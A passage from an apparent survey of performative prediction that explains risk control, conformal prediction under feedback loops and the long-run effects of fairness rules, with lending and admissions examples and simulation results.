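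Picking the lowest threshold that passes could favor thresholds whose harm the sample understates. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, on any fixed data, a stricter threshold never increases anyone's loss. True tested harm then crosses the limit at one threshold. The bank can choose a lower threshold only if the sample understates harm at the crossing point by more than c, and the chance of this is the same as for any threshold fixed in advance.

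*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does not make this assumption. Its method searches outward from a safe policy and requires the chosen candidate, and every candidate between it and the safe policy, to pass.

### When to stop loosening

A bank could satisfy any limit by approving nobody, so Li and colleagues also let it set a tolerance Δ for how far below the limit the final harm may be. The minimum step in the procedure is

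(Δ − 2c)/(2τ)

because the final harm is at least the limit minus 2c minus 2τ times the last step. In the example with Δ = 0.01 and no sampling error, the minimum step is 0.0083. The second step is only 0.0039, so the bank stops at 0.9336.

The minimum step also limits the number of rounds, and the bank has to divide its total failure probability δ among them. More rounds require a larger c, which shrinks the minimum step and allows still more rounds, so the bank has to solve for c and the number of rounds together before it starts. If there is no solution, it stays at the safe threshold. Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ, harm is within the limit at every deployment, both in the test and after people respond, and the final harm is within Δ of the limit.

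### The credit simulation

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit dataset, which they rebalanced so that about 43% of applicants had a serious delinquency. A simulated lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − v and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if doing so gets them approved.

An ordinary test is almost useless here because everyone up to 0.3 above the cutoff has already moved below it. Raising the cutoff by less than 0.3 therefore doesn't change the harm the test measures, even though a new group of applicants will get in as soon as they respond to the change. Only the step margin keeps the lender from raising the cutoff too fast.

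Harm was the share of applicants who received automatic approval and then became seriously delinquent, and its limit was 0.3. The tolerance was 0.082, the failure probability was 10%, and each round used 2,000 observations. The calculated upper bound on the sensitivity s was 1.38. In 1,000 runs with τ = 1, which is below this bound, harm still stayed within the limit both in the tests and after deployment. The true sensitivity was probably well below 1.38. The share of runs that ended outside the target range of 0.218 to 0.3 was close to zero for τ = 1 and τ = 2, and rose above 10% somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. Larger values of τ made the steps smaller and the runs longer.

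Sampling error uses up most of the tolerance. If the lender allows for 200 rounds, c is about 0.035, so 2c takes up 0.07 of the 0.082. With τ = 1, this leaves a minimum step of about 0.006. With the same amount of data and a tolerance of 0.07, the lender would never leave its safe threshold.

The method can also limit the average of the worst 10% of losses, which suits rare but costly events such as serious delinquency, which only 6.4% of applicants had in the original data. A shift in their outcomes hardly changes the overall average, but it can change the average of the worst tenth ten times as much, so τ must be ten times as large. Li and colleagues used 10,000 observations per round for this version.

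A real lender faces two difficulties that the simulation leaves out. The procedure only ever loosens, and the lender lacks repayment data on applicants the model would approve only after loosening. Human reviewers approve some of these applicants, but probably not a representative group.

The step margin also assumes that people have fully responded to the last threshold. In the example, suppose the bank retrains after deploying 0.9375 while people still behave as they did under 1. The next threshold that passes is 0.914, and harm eventually rises to 0.129 because the margin covered only one step, while people still had two to respond to.

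*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin in automatic control. A safety threshold calibrated under one control policy is not valid for the next, so the method adds an offset based on how much the two policies differ.

### Prediction sets that are valid at the stable point

Some constraints concern the accuracy of a model's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction replaces a single forecast with a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The usual version, split conformal prediction, holds some observations out of training and scores each by how badly the model predicted it, for example by the absolute error.

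Suppose there are 99 such scores and the target is 90%. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than the 90th smallest. If a new observation comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This reasoning fails after deployment because the new observation comes from a different distribution. In the running example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, suppose individual watch times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes. A platform that calibrates the model θ = 1.5 on the data induced by θ = 1 gets an interval of about 1.34 to 1.66 minutes. After deployment, the average watch time rises to 1.75 minutes, and the interval contains only about 20% of watch times.

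Mahrous and Di Pietro look for sets that are valid at the stable point. Their transfer theorem covers a model at distance d from the stable point that the organization has calibrated on fresh data induced by that same model. At the stable point, its sets contain the true outcome with probability at least

1 − α − Ld

where L is the sensitivity in total variation.

The proof starts with data induced by the deployed model. The ranking argument applies there, so coverage is at least 1 − α. If the calibrated set stays fixed but the data are instead induced by the stable point, the probability that the set contains the outcome changes by at most the total variation between the two distributions, which is at most Ld. This bound holds for every possible calibration sample, so it also holds on average over them.

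With a standard deviation of 1 minute, L is about 0.2. The model 1.875 is 0.125 minutes from the stable point, so the theorem guarantees that its coverage is at least 87.5%. Its actual coverage is about 89.8%.

Coverage of the deployed model on its own data does not depend on L. It only requires calibrating after people have responded to the model, so the first people to face a new model have no valid prediction sets. The theorem also assumes that people respond to the model and not to the sets. If a bank charged more when its interval was wide, for example, recalibration would change people's behavior.

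### How much data the stable point costs

Feedback makes the stable point harder to estimate. In the running example, the stable point is a/(1 − b), so an error of 0.01 in a becomes an error of 0.02 when b = 0.5 and 0.1 when b = 0.9. To estimate the stable point as accurately as it could without feedback, the platform has to reduce its error in a by a factor of 1/(1 − b), which takes 1/(1 − b)² times as much data.

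Mahrous and Di Pietro turned this into a general lower bound. For L below 1, no method that gives informative sets can guarantee a shortfall in coverage smaller than the order of 1/((1 − L)√n) from n observations. The data needed for a given shortfall therefore grows like 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 takes about 4 times as much as L = 0, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as much. Their method of averaging later models comes close to this rate when the contraction ratio ρ is similar to L. A method with weaker assumptions about the loss needs data on the order of 1/(1 − L)³, or about 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9 as at L = 0.

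These multipliers are order-of-magnitude estimates. In a simulation of the running example, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that reaching a shortfall of 0.02 took about 107/(1 − b)² + 97 observations, so b = 0.5 required 2.6 times as many as no feedback, rather than 4 times as many. The feedback they call L in this simulation is the slope b; the total-variation sensitivity is only about 0.4b.

### What a sensitivity of 1 or more rules out

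Mahrous and Di Pietro also proved that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative sets in every loop. Their proof uses two loops with a yes-or-no outcome. In one, the probability of "yes" is always slightly higher than the model predicts, so retraining pushes the prediction up to almost 1. In the other, it is always slightly lower, so the prediction falls to almost 0. At these stable points, the only valid set that leaves out an outcome is "yes" in the first loop and "no" in the second. If the difference between the loops is small enough, the organization cannot tell from n observations which one it is in.

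This is a worst-case statement. For each method and sample size, the method fails on some loop, but a larger sample could tell the same two loops apart. Other loops with a high L are easy to calibrate. In the running example with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes, L is about 2, yet retraining converges to 2 minutes, and calibrating there gives a valid interval of about 1.84 to 2.16. Like ε, L depends on the units of the prediction. The paper's advice to estimate L and weaken the feedback if L is 1 or more is therefore too strict for many organizations.

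Li and colleagues have no such cutoff, and their bound on s in the credit simulation was above 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that controlling a risk is different from guaranteeing coverage, but Li and colleagues list "the set misses the outcome" among the losses their framework can handle. Keeping the average of that loss below α is the same as guaranteeing coverage of 1 − α. Li and colleagues' method is consistent with the impossibility result because it may keep a set too wide to be informative.

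### The credit experiment with prediction intervals

Mahrous and Di Pietro used the same public credit data as Li and colleagues, with simulated applicants who manipulate their features. They compared ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on data from before the manipulation, with their own method of retraining, averaging and fresh calibration. As manipulation grew stronger, coverage of the ordinary intervals fell well below the 90% target, while their width hardly changed. Coverage under the new method stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider.

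The comparison changes both the model's training and its calibration. Fresh calibration alone would restore coverage for whichever model is deployed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. Retraining helps in a different way, by giving the organization less reason to replace the model soon and calibrate again.

An organization that cannot wait for the loop to settle can prepare for the worst response instead. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) builds prediction sets that stay valid when people alter their features in response to the model, under assumptions about which alterations are possible. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that such sets may be wider than necessary if the actual response is milder.

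### Why a small total violation allows large early ones

Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, limit the total violation over many rounds instead of the violation in each. They seek the constrained optimum, assuming that the model shifts the data linearly. In every round, the organization deploys both its current model and a randomly altered version, then compares the resulting data to estimate how strongly the model shifts them. As in dual ascent, violations are penalized through a multiplier that rises with each one, but the model takes only one gradient step per round. Over T rounds, the total extra loss and the total violation each grow at most like √T. Ignoring constants, the average violation is therefore at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

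The multiplier starts at zero, where the constraint has no effect, and rises only when the constraint is violated. Suppose the platform in the running example caps its prediction at 1.6 minutes and starts from 2. The multiplier has to reach 0.1 to hold the prediction at 1.6. For T = 10,000 the step size is 1/√T = 0.01, so the excess over the cap has to add up to 10 minutes, such as 0.4 minutes in each of 25 rounds. The prediction also moves slowly, and even with exact slopes it stays above the cap for about 170 rounds. With a longer horizon, the steps are smaller and the multiplier takes longer to build up. The total violation therefore grows like √T, while the average violation per round shrinks.

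Yan and Cao also let rounds below the limit cancel out rounds above it, so 100 rounds at 0.5 over the limit and 500 rounds at 0.1 under it add up to zero. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, prevent this by summing the squares of only the violations, which also penalizes large violations more. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also studies a total that counts only violations. Even without cancellation, a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds could come from a violation of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds.

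The violation total leaves out the randomly altered models, which make up half of all deployments. In simulations of a regression problem and an investment portfolio, the average violation converged to zero or below, but that average has the same two limitations.

This method handles constraints whose formula the organization knows in advance, such as a cap on the prediction. It does not handle a cap on average viewing, which depends on how people respond. Because the formula is known, the organization could instead check each model before deploying it and never break the constraint. Yan and Cao accept violations because finding the nearest permitted model in every round can take a lot of computation when the constraints are complicated.

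### What each method needs to know

| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Protection during the first deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Performative Risk Control | A threshold without losses and an upper bound on s | Average harm within the limit, with high probability |
| Conformal prediction at the stable point | A bound on feedback strength, to plan the amount of data | None until calibration on fresh data is complete |
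| Yan and Cao's updates | The constraint as a formula, and that the response is linear | None |

A safe starting point is easier to find when refusing to act is harmless. A lender can send every application to a human reviewer, but a hospital has no option that never harms a patient. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) requires only a fallback policy whose risk is within the limit, so the policy may still cause some losses.

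Their method and that of Prinster and colleagues also need no bound on sensitivity, because they address a different kind of shift, a change in how often the organization takes each action. The organization knows how often its old and new policies would take each action. If the new policy would show a video twice as often, the organization can give past outcomes of showing that video twice the weight. This assumes that people react to each action as they did before, which would be false if viewers grew tired of a video.

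### If sensitivity is underestimated

If τ is too small, harm in Performative Risk Control can exceed the limit by up to (s − τ) times the step. In the example with τ = 0.3 instead of 0.6, the first threshold is 0.923 and harm is 0.115. The bank would see the violation in its next data, but the procedure would stop there because it never raises a threshold. A bank should therefore add a rule for raising the threshold again when harm exceeds the limit.

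It can also cap the size of each step. With steps of at most 0.01, the excess in the example could never be more than 0.005, even without a step margin. Capping the steps requires more rounds and a somewhat larger sampling margin.

Setting τ far too high is safe but can make the method useless. In the credit simulation with τ = 10, no minimum step would satisfy the tolerance, so the lender would never leave its safe threshold.

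Engineers face the same dilemma in safe Bayesian optimization, which tunes a system while trying only settings it considers safe. A well-known family of methods needs an upper bound on a norm that measures how irregular the unknown function can be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a bound that is too low easily leads to unsafe trials, while one that is too high can stop the search. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they typically know. A bank is better off if it can derive s from its lending rule. If it only has measurements from past thresholds, these give a lower bound on s, and τ remains a guess.

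For conformal prediction, underestimating L leads to collecting too little data and ending up further from the stable point than planned, but fresh calibration still protects the model in use. Yan and Cao's method estimates the response as it goes, so it does not need a sensitivity value that could be underestimated, but its guarantee fails if the response is not roughly linear.

Monitoring can catch mistakes that calibration missed. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses "testing by betting", in which a monitor bets on each new outcome against the claim that the risk is within its limit. If the claim is true, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%, so a gain of that size is good evidence of a violation. The monitor needs no estimate of sensitivity, but it can raise the alarm only after some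 harm has occurred.

### When harm cannot be undone

Keeping total or average harm low does little good if the early harm is permanent. If a bank ruins its first hundred borrowers, being strict with the next five hundred does not repair the damage. Of the three methods, only Performative Risk Control limits harm at each deployment from the start, so it is the natural choice if the bank has a safe threshold and a believable bound on s.

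A guarantee in expectation, such as that of Prinster and colleagues, limits the average harm over all the samples the organization might have drawn, so harm can exceed the limit for some samples. A method that causes harm of 0.05 for nine samples out of ten and 0.55 for the tenth averages 0.1 and would meet a limit of 0.1. Conformal coverage is also an average of this kind. With 99 calibration scores and a target of 90%, actual coverage typically differs from the target by about three percentage points.

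Guo and colleagues instead bound the probability of exceeding the limit in each separate round, and their bound holds only approximately, for long histories. With a failure probability of 10% per round, an organization could expect up to five violations in 50 rounds. Li and colleagues bound the probability of any violation in the whole sequence, though their credit simulation used a large-sample approximation for the sampling margin.

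Making a violation much less likely takes little extra data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, cutting the total failure probability over 200 rounds from 10% to 0.1% widens the sampling margin by only about 25%. The wider margin does not protect against an error in s, so a bank that fears irreversible harm should be most cautious in choosing the step margin and the size of its steps.

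## What fairness rules imposed at each retraining do in the long run

Organizations adopt fairness rules to help a disadvantaged group, but a model can satisfy such a rule at every retraining without helping anyone. Researchers have studied the long-run effects of fairness rules more than those of any other constraint on a retraining loop.

Most of this work concerns two rules. Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay.

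### How a rule can do harm after one round

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a single round of lending. A repaid loan raises the applicant's credit score, a default lowers it, and a rejection leaves it unchanged on average. The delayed impact of a rule is the change it causes in a group's average score.

Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, so a loan helps a borrower on average only if the probability of repayment is above 67%. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so it profits on average only above 80%. In a small disadvantaged group, repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while in the large group they are spread evenly from 75% to 100%. Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 20% of the small group and 80% of the large one.

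If the bank approves the most reliable share q of the disadvantaged group, the group's average score changes by 75q − 112.5q². Liu and colleagues call the graph of this change against q the outcome curve. Here it peaks at an approval rate of 33% and falls below zero above 67%. The table applies when the disadvantaged group is so small that the bank does not change its policy for the large group.

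| Policy | Approval rate in the small group | Change in its average score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | +10.5 |
| Best for the group's scores | 33% | +12.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 58% | +5.7 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −12 |

Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity lowers the smaller group's average score if that group is small enough and the larger group's approval rate exceeds the rate at which the smaller group's outcome curve crosses zero. Without a rule, the bank never lowers that average if it needs a higher repayment probability to profit than borrowers need to benefit. A smaller increase in lending than parity requires would help the group. In the example, any approval rate between 20% and 47% is better for the group than no rule.

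Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity does harm and demographic parity helps. Equal opportunity can also make the bank approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. This happens if the bank was already approving a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's.

The results depend on what happens to the scores of people the bank rejects. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, also simulated a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting, but rejected applicants lost 50 points. On average, a loan is then better for an applicant's score than a rejection if the probability of repayment is above 44%, compared with 67% when rejection leaves the score unchanged.

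Their simulation drew 500,000 applicants from US credit data and varied how much weight the bank's policy put on lowering the worse-off group's rejection rate. Without this weight, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. For every cutoff from there down to about 580, some more lenient policy was at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group after scores had changed, and better for one of them. The bank can benefit because borrowers who repay are more profitable when they next apply. Like the 2018 analysis, this one covers only a single round.

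### When demographic parity prevents exclusion

Over many rounds, a small difference between groups can grow until one group is shut out. In *Dynamic fairness*, Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) analyzed an institution with a fixed number of places. In their example, 300 people, 100 of them from a protected group, compete for 50 places each round. A group's average score loses half its value each round and gains 5 times the share of its members that the institution accepts.

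The institution accepts the 50 people with the highest scores, who in this model are exactly the people who would succeed. It therefore makes no mistakes and satisfies equal opportunity. But any initial lead grows, because the group with more places improves faster. When the groups are nearly equal, the gap between their averages widens by about 40% per round. In the end the protected group has an average of 0 and no places, while the other group has an average of 2.5.

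Under demographic parity, the institution accepts a sixth of each group. Both groups then gain the same amount, the gap halves every round, and both averages approach 1.67. The population's total score is the same as before, so the rule only divides it equally.

This result depends on places being scarce. The model's scores follow an exponential distribution, so small gaps grow only if there are places for fewer than about 37% of people. The result also depends on the assumption that acceptance always helps a group, even if the person accepted would not have succeeded. In the lending example, by contrast, a loan to an unreliable borrower lowers the group's average.

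### When a rule keeps a group behind

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, reached a less favorable conclusion. One of their examples is a college that retrains its admission model every year. Applicants look at last year's model and improve their qualifications if doing so would get them admitted and be worth the effort. People label a few of the applications in the training data, and the previous model labels the rest.

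If the college enforces a fairness rule every year, it lowers the cutoff for the disadvantaged group, so that group's applicants have less reason to improve. Xie and Zhang proved that the disadvantaged group, meaning the one that would have the lower acceptance rate without the rule, stays disadvantaged the following year if applicants know the cutoff accurately enough. For example, suppose the rule lowers the group's cutoff by 0.2, and the group's acceptance rate without the rule would be 25 percentage points below the other group's initial rate. The theorem then applies if applicants' errors about the cutoff have a standard deviation below 0.1.

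Xie and Zhang proved that, for some populations, the disadvantaged group overtakes the other one when the rule is not imposed. This would reverse the gap instead of closing it. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that the rule helps in the long run, but it does not prove that the rule leaves the disadvantaged group worse off.

The two analyses reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different effects of acceptance on later applicants. In the model of Paaßen and colleagues, each acceptance raises the group's future scores. In the college model, every new group of applicants starts from the same distribution of qualifications, so earlier admissions do not help later applicants, and only the effect on incentives remains. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, call the two effects "leg-up" and "lack of motivation".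 They found that the same rule can reduce or widen the long-run gap in qualifications, depending on which effect is stronger and on how the groups' features differ.

The theorem about staying behind assumes that the model labels each application at random, using its estimated probability that the applicant is qualified. If the college instead treats the model's yes-or-no decisions as correct labels, it counts everyone it admitted as qualified, and each new model is more lenient than the last. With few enough human labels, the college ends up admitting everyone, which could not happen if the number of places were fixed. When everyone is admitted, demographic parity holds perfectly, but applicants no longer have any reason to improve.

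In the model of college access in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance differences between groups keep reappearing after the groups reach demographic parity. If the group with more highly qualified members gets even a small advantage from its social network, the gap can become permanent.

### Equal groups at a lower level

A fairness constraint that is satisfied in testing at a fixed point also holds in deployment, but this doesn't show that people are better off there. In the model from *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018), the same rule can lead to either a good or a bad fixed point.

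Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified. An institution can tell who is qualified, has unlimited places, gains 1 from each qualified person it selects and loses 4 on each unqualified one. The share of a group that it selects affects how many people in that group make the effort to qualify. If it selects 80% of a group, 80% are qualified in the next round, and if it selects 20%, 20% are. Without a fairness rule, the institution selects exactly the qualified people, so the qualified shares stay at 80% and 20%.

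Demographic parity leaves the institution two sensible options. It can select 80% of both groups, including some unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, or 20% of both, turning away qualified people from the other group. The first option is better for the institution if the disadvantaged group makes up less than a fifth of the population, and the second is better if it makes up more.

In the next round, the two groups are equally qualified, at 80% under the first option and at 20% under the second. Both states are fixed points at which demographic parity holds exactly. But at the lower one, the disadvantaged group has gained nothing and the other group has lost a great deal. An audit that compared only selection rates could not distinguish the two states. Mouzannar and colleagues also found cases where the groups would become equal without any rule, but demographic parity prevents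 it.

An organization can also satisfy a fairness rule by refusing everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulated bail decisions in which the outcome is known only for people who are released. Two of the learning methods reached zero disparity under equal opportunity by denying bail to everyone.

### What the simulations found

Most evidence on the long-run effects of fairness rules comes from theory and simulation. Ordinary credit datasets cover only one lending policy, and testing others that may harm a group would be hard to justify.

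*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using a public income dataset for the starting population. Repaid loans increase borrowers' wealth. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The lender maximizes its profit minus a penalty for unequal treatment or unequal wealth, and adjusts the weight on this penalty by dual ascent. The table gives averages over ten runs of 3,000 episodes each, in which the lender uses a learning method that takes people's responses into account.

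| What the lender penalizes | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Unequal approval of applicants who would repay | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Unequal average wealth | 46.5 | 4.91 |

The equal opportunity penalty reduced the difference in approval rates to 0.01, as intended. Its weight then dropped, and the lender went back to maximizing profit. Men started wealthier and applied more, and they ended up with four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at around 5% to 7% and later fell to 1.8%. Results varied considerably between runs, so the final wealth gap was not clearly different from the gap without a penalty.

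Rules about outcomes can also fail to narrow the gap. When the lender instead tried to raise the average wealth of the poorer group, the gap grew to 3,082, because women's wealth increased about ten times as much as men's. The simulation assumes that defaulting does not make a borrower poorer, so it cannot reproduce the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues described.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated 768 combinations of lending policy, bank costs and changes in credit scores, repeating each until its average result was precise enough, for 6,844 runs in total. The difference in approval rates between white and Black applicants grew by 3.2% on average, and by at least 10% in about 17% of the combinations. It grew less when the lender maximized profit than when it enforced equal opportunity, and the choice between these two policies explained about 77%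 of the variation in how much the difference grew at its worst.

This does not mean that profit maximization led to a smaller difference, because she and her colleagues subtracted the initial difference from the largest later one. A policy that starts out very unequal can still do well on this measure. They also judged a rule about people who would repay by its effect on approval rates for all applicants. Their method is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the lending study, only 5 of the 15 factors and combinations of factors had more than a negligible effect.

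### Tracking the outcome as well as the rule

To find out whether a rule helps, an organization has to measure the outcome the rule is supposed to improve, such as credit scores, wealth or qualifications. The measurement should cover the whole group, including people the organization rejected and people who stopped applying. In the simulation by Palit and colleagues, the problem would have been visible in the number of applications and loans per person while approval rates looked fair.

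The choice of outcome also matters, because accuracy can be a misleading sign of success. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores fall by 150 points after a default and never rise. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, its decisions became more accurate after deployment, but only because borrowers who defaulted became easier to reject correctly. The applicants' average probability of repayment fell.

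A group average can hide harm to the people a rule brings in. In the first lending example, equal opportunity raises the group's average score by 5.7 points, but the lowest-scoring borrowers the bank approves have only a 42% chance of repaying and lose 55 points on average. The bank can detect this harm by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as the Wisconsin study did with its risk labels. If those just above end up worse off, the loans are hurting them.

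This comparison leaves out effects on the group as a whole, such as discouraging people from applying. To measure these, a bank could introduce the rule in a random half of its regions and follow the outcome in both halves for several rounds of retraining.

Signs of a possible future gap between groups can appear before outcomes change. *Equal Improvability* (2022) gives an example in which demographic parity holds, but one group's rejected applicants are much further from the cutoff than the other's. The applicants who are further away have less reason to try again, so the gap may widen. The paper proposes a rule that equalizes, across groups, the share of rejected applicants who could gain acceptance with a fixed amount of effort. In its simulations over several rounds, this rule helped make the groups' features more alike.

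For checks after every retraining, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites methods by Chugg and colleagues that limit false alarms, as the betting monitor does, and also correct for uneven sampling. The correction matters here because people who have stopped applying are missing from the bank's records, and the bank would have to find them some other way, such as through a survey or credit bureau data.
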